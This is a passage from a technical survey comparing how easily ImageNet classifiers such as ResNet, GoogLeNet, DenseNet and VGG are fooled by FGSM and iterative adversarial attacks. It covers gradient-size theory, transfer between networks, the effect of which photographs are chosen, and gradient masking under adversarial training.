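For ResNet-34 at ε = 0.01, this share is (83.44 − 19.10) / 80.90, or 79.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that FGSM never corrects an image the network had misclassified. If it corrects a few, the true share is slightly higher. Each cell below gives the percentage lost from first place, then the percentage lost from the top five.

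| ε | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.5 / 41.2 | 76.9 / 45.3 | 75.4 / 31.5 |
| 0.02 | 92.0 / 58.8 | 88.1 / 63.0 | 88.3 / 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 96.0 / 73.6 | 93.5 / 75.7 | 93.4 / 64.3 |
| 0.10 | 96.2 / 76.6 | 93.8 / 77.5 | 93.1 / 65.9 |

On the top-1 measure, DenseNet-161 has no clear advantage over GoogLeNet. Its lead of 1.6 points at ε = 0.01 could be chance, and at 0.02 both are at about 88 per cent. ResNet-34 does worse than both at every step size, by two to five points. On the top-5 measure, DenseNet-161 leads clearly, by nine points or more, and GoogLeNet rather than ResNet-34 loses the most. Sen and Dasgupta's conclusion therefore holds for keeping the true label among the five most likely, but not for keeping it first. The experiment also can't show that dense connections are responsible for the top-5 lead, because it used one trained copy of each network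 and DenseNet-161 has almost five times as many layers as ResNet-34.

DenseNet-161 also seems harder to fool in Sen and Dasgupta's other experiment, in which they pasted a small adversarial patch onto each photograph to make the network predict a chosen class. Patches of 64 by 64 pixels succeeded 93 to 98 per cent of the time on ResNet-34, but never more than 48 per cent of the time on DenseNet-161. However, the search for some of DenseNet-161's patches may have failed, as it probably did for one of GoogLeNet's five. That patch, of a cockerel, worked less than 1 per cent of the time, while the other four each fooled GoogLeNet more than 95 per cent of the time. A network that four patches fool so easily is unlikely to be immune to the fifth.

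### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su and colleagues covered more networks and measured vulnerability differently. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε at which I-FGSM could make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong label. A larger ε means the network is harder to fool. The attack succeeded on nearly every image, so success rates would all be close to 100 per cent, but the smallest ε can still separate the networks.

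In one study, networks of the same family needed image changes of similar size to be fooled, even when their depths and parameter counts differed widely. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper versions needed slightly larger changes. AlexNet, an eight-layer design from 2012 with about 60 million parameters, was the hardest to fool, even compared with VGG-16, which has more than twice as many parameters.

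They also found a trade-off with accuracy, which they fitted with the formula

smallest ε = 0.029 · ln(classification error) + 0.062

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 9.6 grey levels for AlexNet (43.1 per cent error), 6.5 for VGG-16 (28.5 per cent) and 2.8 for NASNet (17.3 per cent), a network designed by an automated search. Halving the error always lowers the result by 0.02, or about five grey levels.

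Su and colleagues fitted the formula to only six of the 18 networks, those on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network was both more accurate and harder to fool. The formula cannot hold for very accurate networks, because the change it predicts reaches zero at an error of about 12 per cent. Low accuracy does not guarantee robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, is about as accurate as AlexNet (59.1 against 56.9 per cent) but was among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet family the relationship reverses, since the deeper versions are both more accurate and slightly harder to fool.

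Neither GoogLeNet nor any DenseNet is among the six networks on the frontier. ResNet-152 is on it and is slightly more accurate than DenseNet-161 (77.8 against 77.6 per cent), so DenseNet-161 could be missing only if it was no harder to fool than ResNet-152. Sen and Dasgupta found DenseNet harder to fool than ResNet, although they tested a much shallower ResNet with a different attack. GoogLeNet's absence likewise implies that it was no harder to fool than VGG-19. The VGG networks therefore resist attacks based on their own gradients comparatively well, even though images made on them fool other networks most often.

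### Why one step rarely reaches a chosen label

Su and colleagues found that FGSM made networks predict a chosen wrong label less than 3 per cent of the time, and that increasing the step size lowered this rate further. They concluded that FGSM is a weak attack and that targeted attacks need several steps.

An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the other 999 classes overtakes the true one, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if one particular class, t, overtakes all the others. Let f_k be the network's score for class k before it converts the scores to probabilities, and let c be the true class. When the network is confident in c, the gradient of the targeted loss is close to ∇f_c − ∇f_t. Stepping against this gradient raises t's score relative to c's, but the other 998 classes have almost no effect on the step's direction, and some of their scores may rise faster than t's.

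In a linear classifier whose classes had unrelated weights, a long enough step would put t first, because t would gain on c and, at about half that rate, on every other class. The opposite happened on ImageNet, so the scores must have stopped following their initial slopes before t could rank first. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can push down whichever class is ahead. With ten steps, it reached the chosen label on most images for all 18 networks.

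### What sets the size of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed a fixed average weight in their linear argument, so the effect of a step grows in proportion to the number of input values, d. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out that weights are usually smaller when a unit has more inputs. Programmers scale the random starting weights so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer, which makes a typical weight about 1/√d for a unit with d inputs. Moving every input by ε in the worst direction then changes the output by about ε · d · 1/√d, or ε√d.

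They proved that the same rule holds for deep networks before training. The argument goes as follows:

1. The gradient of a class score at one pixel value is a sum over every path from that value to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU blocks it.
2. The weights are random with mean zero, so contributions from different paths cancel on average when the gradient is squared. Only the squared contribution of each path remains.
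3. At a unit with m inputs, the squared weight averages 2/m and the ReLU lets the signal through half the time. Each unit on the path therefore contributes a factor of 1/m.
4. The product of these factors is the probability of following that path backwards from the output, choosing one of the m inputs at random at each unit. Every such walk ends at some pixel value, so the probabilities add up to 1 over the whole image. If all d values are in similar positions, each receives 1/d.

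The typical gradient at each pixel value is therefore 1/√d, and the L1 norm, which determines the effect of an FGSM step, is proportional to √d. Depth, width, filter size and the number of parallel branches cancel out. Because ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161 take inputs of the same size, their own gradients are predicted to harm them about equally. Sen and Dasgupta's results are broadly consistent with this, as the shares of top-1 accuracy lost differ by at most five points.

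The proof applies only to untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient's L1 norm grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to fool. They also compared networks with the same architecture but different training methods, and found that the average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly.

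VGG and the 2014 version of GoogLeNet come closest to meeting the proof's assumptions. ResNet's shortcuts don't meet them, because they copy a signal with a fixed weight of 1 and the proof assumes random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the principle to extend to residual networks but did not prove it. The proof does not cover batch normalisation either.

DenseNet also differs in its transition layers, which shrink the grid by averaging 2-by-2 blocks of values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that averaging over n values reduces the gradient by a factor of √n in an untrained network. Each of DenseNet's three transition layers should therefore halve the gradient, making it eight times smaller in total. In their tests on CIFAR-10, trained networks with average pooling were harder to fool than networks that used max pooling or skipped positions. However, the benefit was smaller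 than predicted, and training had made the gradients about ten times larger than at the start. Average pooling could be one reason for DenseNet-161's better top-5 results, but nobody has tested this on the ImageNet networks.

Confidence also affects the size of the gradient. If q_k is the probability the network gives to class k, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇J = Σ q_k (∇f_k − ∇f_c), summed over every class k except the true class c

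When the network assigns the true class a probability of 99 per cent, the remaining q_k add up to 0.01, which shrinks the gradient but not the FGSM step. Whether the step succeeds depends on how far the true class leads the other classes and how quickly the step reduces that lead. For example, on the tiger shark photograph, GoogLeNet assigned the correct class only 34.8 per cent and DenseNet-161 assigned it 99.3 per cent, yet a step of 0.02 fooled both.

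Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients are much smaller on training images than on new ones, and that this gap widens as training continues. If Sen and Dasgupta's 5,000 images include training images, their results probably understate how easily FGSM fools these networks on new photographs. Input size could account for part of the accuracy trade-off that Su and colleagues reported. The standard version of NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide, while VGG takes images 224 pixels wide, so the √d rule alone would make NASNet about 1.5 times as sensitive. The fitted formula gives a ratio of 2.3. Input size cannot explain why MobileNet-0.50-160, which takes images only 160 pixels wide, was still among the easiest to fool.

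### Measurements on newer weights

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured gradient sizes for publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The average L1 norm was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50, and 3,892 and 2,408 for two sizes of Swin Transformer, which uses attention instead of ordinary convolutions. Architecture changed the average by a factor of 1.6 at most. Training on adversarial examples changed it far more, reducing ResNet-50's average to 57.

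Their formulas imply that they used normalised inputs. On that scale, an average norm of 3,013 means that a step of one grey level would raise the loss by about 50 if the network stayed linear, far more than is needed to cause an error. The norm varies widely between images. On the 0.25 per cent of images where a ten-step attack failed against the standard ResNet-50, it averaged only 0.03. Such a small gradient may mean that the image is hard to attack, or that the gradient does not show how to attack it, a problem called gradient masking.

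*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks architectures by theoretical upper limits on how fast a network's scores can change, calculated from the most each layer can stretch a signal. It ranks DenseNet-121 as the least robust, followed by VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Such limits can be far above the true rate of change. If every layer has a stretching factor of 1, the paper's formulas give 1 for VGG-16, about 2,000 for ResNet-18 and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet-121. VGG-16 would then be the most robust of the three, although the paper ranks it as less robust than ResNet-18.

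VGG-16 was also the hardest to fool in Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. A 20-step attack that could change each pixel by at most eight grey levels fooled it on 56 per cent of images, compared with 89 per cent for ResNet-18 and 95 per cent for DenseNet-121. Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained these networks on adversarial examples, so the order may not hold for networks trained without them. Still, DenseNet was the easiest of the three convolutional networks to fool, which is further evidence that its apparent robustness in Sen and Dasgupta's test is not a general property of the design.

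Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, took 36 architectures with public ImageNet weights, including ResNets and DenseNets, and attacked each with its own gradient on all 50,000 validation images. They used a 20-step attack, so their results do not show how a single step performs.

In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) used FGSM on 500 images that all their networks classified correctly. At ε = 0.001, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 94.2 per cent of them and the small network MobileNetV2 on 90.8 per cent. They state that pixel values ran from −1 to 1, which would make this step an eighth of a grey level. That seems too small to fool the networks so often, because a step more than four times as large fooled ResNet-34 on only 80 per cent of its images.

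Their image-quality scores suggest an explanation. At ε = 0.001, the scores correspond to an average (root mean square) change of about 0.7 grey levels. This would result if the software had rounded every altered value down to a whole number, which would lower half of them by one grey level and leave the rest unchanged. At ε = 0.05 and above, the scores also imply that ResNet-50's images changed twice as much as MobileNetV2's. Mukta and colleagues report that images made on either network fooled the other every time, more often than images made with that network's own gradient did. An error in input scaling is a more likely cause than perfect transfer, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the networks.

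## Which networks fool which on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues compared five networks and found that GoogLeNet was the weakest source of FGSM images and the easiest to fool with them. Later researchers tested other networks and also found that transfer is often much stronger in one direction than the other. VGG was the best source in several of these experiments but the worst in another.

### Five networks and 100 photographs

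Each row is a source network and each column is a target network. The cells give the percentage of photographs that the target misclassified after one gradient-sign step of about 23 grey levels. The diagonal shows attacks that use the target's own gradient, and the averages exclude it.

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 88 | 73 | 75 | 78 | 85 | 77.8 |
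| ResNet-101 | 71 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 84 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 66 | 72 | 90 | 75 | 77 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 75 | 80 | 77 | 100 | 92 | 81.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 54 | 59 | 60 | 75 | 98 | 62.0 |
| Average | 66.5 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 84.5 | |

The other networks correctly classified 38 per cent of the adversarial images made with GoogLeNet, but only 19 per cent of those made with VGG-16. GoogLeNet correctly classified only 15.5 per cent of the images made with the other four networks.

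The averages slightly favour VGG-16, because its targets include GoogLeNet, the easiest network to fool, and GoogLeNet's targets do not. But the gap is real, since on the three ResNets alone, VGG-16's images succeeded 77 per cent of the time and GoogLeNet's 58 per cent. With 100 photographs, each cell has a standard error of four to five points. If the three ResNets always failed on the same photographs, their average would be no more precise than a single cell, but the gap would still be about three standard errors.

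GoogLeNet is a weak source only against the ResNets. Against VGG-16, it did as well as ResNet-50 (75 per cent each) and slightly better than ResNet-101 (71 per cent). VGG-16's lead over ResNet-152 is also less certain, since their averages on the three targets they share are 83 and 78 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The lead is larger on the stricter top-5 measure, where the averages on the same targets are 66 and 52 per cent.

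Liu and colleagues also tried a single step along the gradient itself, rather than its signs, scaled to almost the same overall size. This step transferred better from every source, but the gains varied widely. GoogLeNet's success on the three ResNets rose from 58 to 78 per cent, while VGG-16's rose from 77 to 83. On the three targets that VGG-16 and ResNet-152 share, both now averaged 87 per cent. Much of GoogLeNet's weakness as an FGSM source, and perhaps all of VGG-16's advantage over ResNet-152, therefore depends on taking signs. FGSM gives small gradient values the same weight as large ones, and the signs of GoogLeNet's smaller values may be a poor guide to other networks.

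### Random noise as a control

Liu and colleagues tested random noise at eight strengths, with 100 draws for each photograph. The table gives the percentage of noisy images that each network misclassified at four of these strengths.

| Size of noise (RMSD, grey levels) | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 14.4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
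| 23.6 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 21.7 | 26.4 | 33.2 |
| 36.5 | 33.5 | 36.9 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 64.4 |

At 23.6 grey levels, close to the size of the FGSM step, noise alone fooled GoogLeNet about twice as often as ResNet-152. GoogLeNet is therefore an easy target partly because it is sensitive to any large change in the image. With the faintest noise, however, GoogLeNet made the fewest errors of the five networks, so it may not be the easiest target at smaller step sizes.

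Noise explains more or less of GoogLeNet's weakness depending on the calculation. On adversarial images from ResNet-101, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the error rate was 84 per cent for GoogLeNet and 71 per cent for ResNet-152. Subtracting the errors that noise alone causes leaves 51 points for GoogLeNet and 54 for ResNet-152, which removes GoogLeNet's disadvantage. But GoogLeNet misclassified more photographs under noise alone, so fewer remained for the attack to affect. If every photograph that fails under noise also fails under attack, the attack fooled GoogLeNet on 77 per cent of the remaining photographs and ResNet-152 on 65 per cent, which preserves most of the original gap.

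### ResNet, DenseNet and batch-normalised VGG

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compares two networks from each of three families, using 5,000 photographs that every network classified correctly and a step of 15 grey levels. The VGG networks have batch normalisation. The cells again give the percentage of images that the target misclassified.

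| Source | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 36.9 | 51.8 | 45.1 | 41.1 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.5 | – | 38.9 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| VGG-13 | 35.5 | 14.8 | – | 58.8 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| VGG-16 | 35.2 | 15.6 | 61.9 | – | 21.1 | 15.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.3 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 41.0 | – | 38.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 45.7 | 33.8 | 48.6 | 41.3 | 43.4 | – |

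With 5,000 photographs, the standard error of each cell is at most 0.7 points, so most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. The rates are lower than Liu and colleagues', as expected with a smaller step.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that attacks transfer much better between networks of similar design. Their FGSM results strongly support this only for VGG. The two VGG networks fooled each other about 60 per cent of the time, but fooled the ResNets and DenseNets only 21 per cent of the time on average. The family effect is smaller between the two DenseNets. DenseNet-121 fooled DenseNet-161 on 38.5 per cent of images, while ResNet-18, the best source from another family, fooled it on 30.0 per cent. The ResNets show almost no family effect. ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-18 slightly less often (48.5 per cent) than DenseNet-121 did (49.3 per cent). Liu and colleagues' ResNets showed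 no family effect either.

### Transfer in one direction

DenseNet-121's images fooled VGG-13 47.6 per cent of the time, but VGG-13's images fooled DenseNet-121 only 19.1 per cent of the time. (Wu, Zhu and colleagues compare the 19.1 per cent with 58.7 per cent in their text, but the second figure comes from an iterative attack.)

The gap of 28.5 points could arise because DenseNet-121 is a better source or because VGG-13 is an easier target. The two ResNets make it possible to estimate each part:

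- As sources attacking the ResNets, DenseNet-121 beat VGG-13 by 13.8 points on ResNet-18 and 19.6 on ResNet-101, an average of 16.7.
- As targets of the ResNets' images, VGG-13 failed more often than DenseNet-121 by 10.7 points with ResNet-18 as the source and 5.7 with ResNet-101, an average of 8.2.

Together these account for about 25 of the 28.5 points, and two thirds of that comes from the difference between the sources. But in the 31-point gap between ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet in Liu and colleagues' table, the same calculation gives about 11 points from ResNet-152 being the better source and 14 from GoogLeNet being the easier target. With so few photographs, both of these estimates could be off by several points.

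Wu, Zhu and colleagues argued that similar decision boundaries cannot by themselves explain one-way transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions. The argument is sound, but it does not make similarity irrelevant. Two networks with similar boundaries can differ in how well their gradients point towards those boundaries and in how close typical photographs are to them.

Similarity between the networks' internal responses has the same limitation. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used centred kernel alignment to score how similarly the layers of many ImageNet networks respond to the same images. The scores for pairs of networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. The least similar pair was DenseNet-201 and a batch-normalised VGG-11, and DenseNets scored low with every other family. Yet in Wu, Zhu and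 colleagues' table, DenseNets fooled batch-normalised VGGs 41 to 49 per cent of the time, more often than ResNet-101 did. The two studies used different members of each family, but a network evidently does not need similar internal responses to be a good source of attacks.

Klause and Bunzel also report that more complex networks tended to be more vulnerable to transferred attacks. The FGSM results above suggest the opposite, since DenseNet-161 was the hardest to fool on average and VGG-13 the easiest. Klause and Bunzel drew their conclusion from a mixture of attacks, including some that use no gradients, so it may not apply to FGSM.

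### The disagreement over VGG

Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that attacks built on the two VGG networks had the lowest transfer rates in their table on every target outside the VGG family. Su and colleagues found the opposite in the largest comparison, which covered 306 ordered pairs of networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were clearly the best sources for FGSM and every other attack they tried. Their charts show higher transfer rates from these two networks than from the others on nearly all the targets.

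Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also found that VGG was the better source. They compared VGG-16 and VGG-19 with three later relatives of GoogLeNet (Inception-v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet-v2). Under FGSM, the VGG networks were the strongest single sources, followed by Inception-ResNet-v2 and then the other two. Combining both VGG networks into one source worked even better.

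The difference in step size between the two sides cannot easily explain their disagreement. Every source in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' table used the same step, so a smaller step should lower all the rates rather than put VGG last. Petrov and Hospedales also tested limits from 0 to 150 grey levels at intervals of five. With the combined VGG source, the average error rate of the tested networks, including the source, rose from 49 per cent at 10 grey levels to 63 per cent at 20 and 90 per cent at 70.

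Input size probably doesn't explain VGG's lead either. Cropping images and adding borders could have distorted Su and colleagues' comparison, but Petrov and Hospedales gave all five networks photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and still found VGG the best source of transferable attacks. They used only 496 photographs, from five classes, that all five networks had classified correctly with at least 98 per cent confidence. This selection makes their transfer rates hard to compare with those of other studies, but it applies equally to every source network.

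Su and colleagues suggest that adversarial images made on VGG transfer well because VGG is a simple stack of convolutions from which the other designs developed. Simplicity alone cannot explain this, because Wu, Zhu and colleagues' VGG networks have the same layout with batch normalisation added, and images made on them transferred worst outside their own family.

### ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 as sources

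*Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports FGSM results for two deep source networks against seven targets, using steps of 16 grey levels on 5,000 photographs. The targets include a batch-normalised VGG-19, three later Inception networks and SENet-154, a 154-layer network that rescales its channels for each image.

| Target | Source ResNet-152 | Source DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
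| VGG-19 | 42.0 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.5 (own gradient) | 38.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 37.5 | 81.5 (own gradient) |
| SENet-154 | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 21.6 | 27.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.9 | 23.9 |

DenseNet-201 was a better source than ResNet-152 on all five targets they share, by 5.6 points on average. This agrees with the 2018 results, in which both DenseNets fooled the VGG networks more often than ResNet-101 did. But DenseNets are not always better sources than ResNets, because ResNet-18 fooled the same VGG networks more often than either DenseNet did. Transfer between ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 is almost equal in the two directions, at 37.5 and 38.9 per cent.

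The low rates on the Inception networks may overstate their resistance. These networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels, so Wu, Wang and colleagues enlarged the adversarial images before testing them, and resizing weakens an attack. The choice of photographs has the opposite effect. All eight source networks classified the photographs correctly, but the Inception networks, VGG-19 and SENet-154 were not among those eight, so some of these other networks' errors would probably have occurred without any attack.

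### Counting attacks that fail on the source

DenseNet-201's lead may also depend on which photographs are counted. The transfer rates above include photographs on which the attack failed against its source network. With each network as its own source, FGSM fooled DenseNet-201 on 81.5 per cent of photographs and ResNet-152 on 71.5 per cent.

Other researchers leave those photographs out. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, define transferability as

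TM = (images that fool the source and the target) / (images that fool the source)

and use only photographs that both networks classify correctly. They did not test FGSM, but their definition can be applied to FGSM results. On the five shared targets, ResNet-152's images succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time and DenseNet-201's 33.4 per cent. If every image that transferred had also fooled its own source, TM would be 27.8/0.715, or 39 per cent, for ResNet-152 and 33.4/0.815, or 41 per cent, for DenseNet-201. The lead would shrink from 5.6 points to about two. In reality some images fool the target but not the source, so TM would be lower than this for both networks, and the published rates do not show by how much.

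The same choice could change the ranking in Liu and colleagues' table. VGG-16's rates would stay the same because it misclassified all 100 of its own images. ResNet-152 misclassified only 88 of its own, so its average on the three targets it shares with VGG-16 could rise from 78 per cent to as much as 88 per cent, above VGG-16's 83 per cent. GoogLeNet misclassified 98 of its own, so its rates could hardly change and it would remain well behind on the ResNets.

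Both ways of counting are reasonable. The rate over all images is useful to an attacker who sends every image to an unknown network, and TM is useful to one who first discards the images that fail to fool the source network.

### The smallest step that fools the source

Transfer rates are much lower when the step is only just long enough to fool the source. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, made adversarial images with the smallest sufficient change on eight networks, using 10,000 ImageNet training photographs that all eight classified correctly. They published rates for these pairs from the same family:

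| First network | Second network | First fools second | Second fools first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| GoogLeNet (Berkeley) | GoogLeNet (Princeton) | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 12.1 | 8.0 |

Rozsa and colleagues found that images transferred mainly between similar networks like these. The family effect is strongest for VGG, as it was in the 2018 comparison, although these VGG networks follow the original design. The two GoogLeNets, which have the same architecture but were trained separately, fooled each other only about one time in seven, so a shared architecture does little to make such small changes transfer.

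This test compares step sizes as well as gradients, because each source needs a different step. Rozsa and colleagues found that images made to fool ResNets generally transferred more widely than those made for other networks, and thought this was because the ResNets needed larger changes. In their example, a photograph of a tiger shark altered along the gradient itself rather than its sign, the largest change to any pixel was 1 grey level for VGG-16, 3 for GoogLeNet, 5 for ResNet-50 and 9 for ResNet-152. A network that is hard to fool gets a longer step, which gives it an advantage as a source that it would lose if every source used the same ε.

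Rozsa and colleagues found that sign steps transferred better than steps along the gradient itself, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Their different ways of matching step sizes also explain this apparent contradiction. Rozsa and colleagues stopped enlarging each step as soon as the source network misclassified the image. By then, a sign step has also changed many pixels that matter little to the source, and they think these changes help it fool other networks. Liu and colleagues gave both kinds of step the same overall size, which removed that advantage.

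A long enough step can make every image transfer. For each of 100 photographs, Liu and colleagues lengthened the step along the signs of VGG-16's gradient until the resulting image fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They succeeded every time, but the hardest photograph needed a change of nearly 87 grey levels, about a third of the full range of pixel values.

### A benchmark from 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. They included FGSM with a step of 16 grey levels and used ResNet-50 as the source. The images fooled these targets, in per cent:

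| Target | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (own gradient) | 49.2 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 |
| Four vision transformers | 11.9 to 19.4 |

This benchmark used only one source network for FGSM, so it cannot show whether VGG is a good source or GoogLeNet a bad one. It supports the finding that VGG is an easy target, which also holds in the 2018 and 2020 results. However, Inception-v3 was much harder to fool than VGG-16, whereas GoogLeNet had been the easiest target for Liu and colleagues. Wang, Ge and colleagues resized all the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels beforehand, so resizing between networks cannot be the reason this time. Inception-v3 may be more robust than GoogLeNet. The smaller step may also matter, since random noise of about this size did not harm GoogLeNet more than VGG-16.

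ResNet-50's images fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled ResNet-50 itself, so VGG-16 must have misclassified at least 5 per cent of the images that way when ResNet-50 did not. This ResNet-50 was also fooled by its own images far less often than Liu and colleagues' copy, which misclassified 90 per cent of its own with a somewhat larger step. The two copies were probably trained differently, so results for networks with the same name are not always comparable.

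The benchmark's rates probably include errors that the networks make without an attack. One target, a network trained to resist adversarial examples, misclassified 40.0 per cent of the FGSM images and only 41.9 per cent under an iterative attack that fooled VGG-16 on 70.8 per cent of images. Such a small increase under a much stronger attack suggests that the network already misclassified most of these photographs when they were unaltered. The ordinary networks are more accurate, so their rates should include fewer of these errors.

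### How the choice of photographs changes the rates

The studies use different photographs and step sizes. The last column shows whether the transfer rate includes photographs on which the attack failed to fool the source network.

| Study | Step (grey levels) | Photographs | Selection | Failed attacks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | about 23 | 100 | Correct on all five networks | Yes |
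| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | 15 | 5,000 | Correct on all networks tested | Yes |
| Su and colleagues | Several | Up to 1,000 | Correct on the source | Yes |
| Petrov and Hospedales | 0 to 150 | 496 | Correct on all five, with high confidence | Yes |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | 16 | 5,000 | Correct on all eight sources | Yes |
| Rozsa and colleagues | Smallest that works | 10,000 | Training images, correct on all eight | No |
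| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 16 | 1,000 | Standard set, apparently unfiltered | Yes |

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the transfer rate depends on the choice of photographs. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs from the 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. For the same attack and the same pair of networks, the transfer rate differed by up to 12.5 points between samples. They used iterative attacks, but the sampling problem is the same for FGSM.

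That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because chance alone would produce a range of about 12 points across 10,000 draws. A rate near 50 per cent, measured on 1,000 photographs, has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws should each lie nearly four standard errors from the average. Two ordinary draws would typically differ by only about two points. Random selection can therefore obscure small differences between networks in a study of this size, but it is very unlikely to make a good source look like a bad one.

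Selecting photographs by a rule has a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues divided their photographs into two nearly equal groups. The "fragile" ones changed label on at least one network after ordinary noise or a change of contrast, and the "hard" ones did not. Images made on ResNet-50 with an iterative attack fooled VGG-16 for 51 per cent of the fragile photographs and 15 per cent of the hard ones. Photographs were also easier to attack when the network gave its top two labels nearly equal probability. Petrov and Hospedales accepted only very confident predictions, so they selected photographs that are harder to attack than average, and their transfer rates at a given step are probably lower than a random sample would give.

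## Noisy gradients and gradient masking

FGSM depends on a single gradient, which can mislead an attacker in two ways. Some defences leave a network with a gradient that does not point towards its weaknesses, so the network looks robust to attacks that use its own gradient, but images made on other networks still fool it. In an undefended network, the gradient can change erratically between almost identical images. Attacks that use this gradient still fool the network itself easily, but the erratic part has little effect on other networks. Researchers call both problems gradient masking, although the first makes a network look more robust than it is, and the second makes it a weaker source of attacks on other networks.

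The term "shattered gradient" is just as ambiguous. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses it for a gradient that is missing or wrong, for example because a defence includes an operation with no derivative. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, following earlier work on skip connections, use it for a gradient that fluctuates like noise between nearby images.

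### Training on single-step images

The best-documented case of masking on ImageNet began as a defence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception-v3 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial photographs. In each batch of 32, they replaced 16 photographs with adversarial versions computed from the network's current gradient. They mostly used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely, y_LL, instead of away from the true class:

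x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

They varied ε at random up to 16 grey levels, because a network trained at one step size became robust only at that size.

The defence raised accuracy under the single-step attack, but hardly at all under an iterative version of it. With a single step of 16 grey levels, the trained network classified 73.9 per cent of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 29.5 per cent for an ordinary Inception-v3. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by less than one point. Under the iterative attack, its accuracy was 1.5 per cent, compared with the ordinary network's 0.7. Kurakin and colleagues thought this weakness mattered less for transferred attacks, because iterative images transferred poorly between their networks.

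### Label leaking

After Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on standard FGSM images, it correctly classified 76.6 per cent of unaltered photographs, but between 86.2 and 88.7 per cent of photographs altered with FGSM. They called this higher accuracy under attack label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the photograph depends on that label. A network trained on many such patterns can learn to infer the label from them.

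The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, as in the least-likely-class variant. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their patterns are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise testing such networks with a single-step attack that does not use the true label, such as one that uses the network's own prediction instead. They also found leaking in the MNIST network Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on adversarial digits, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 digits, so few that no one had noticed.

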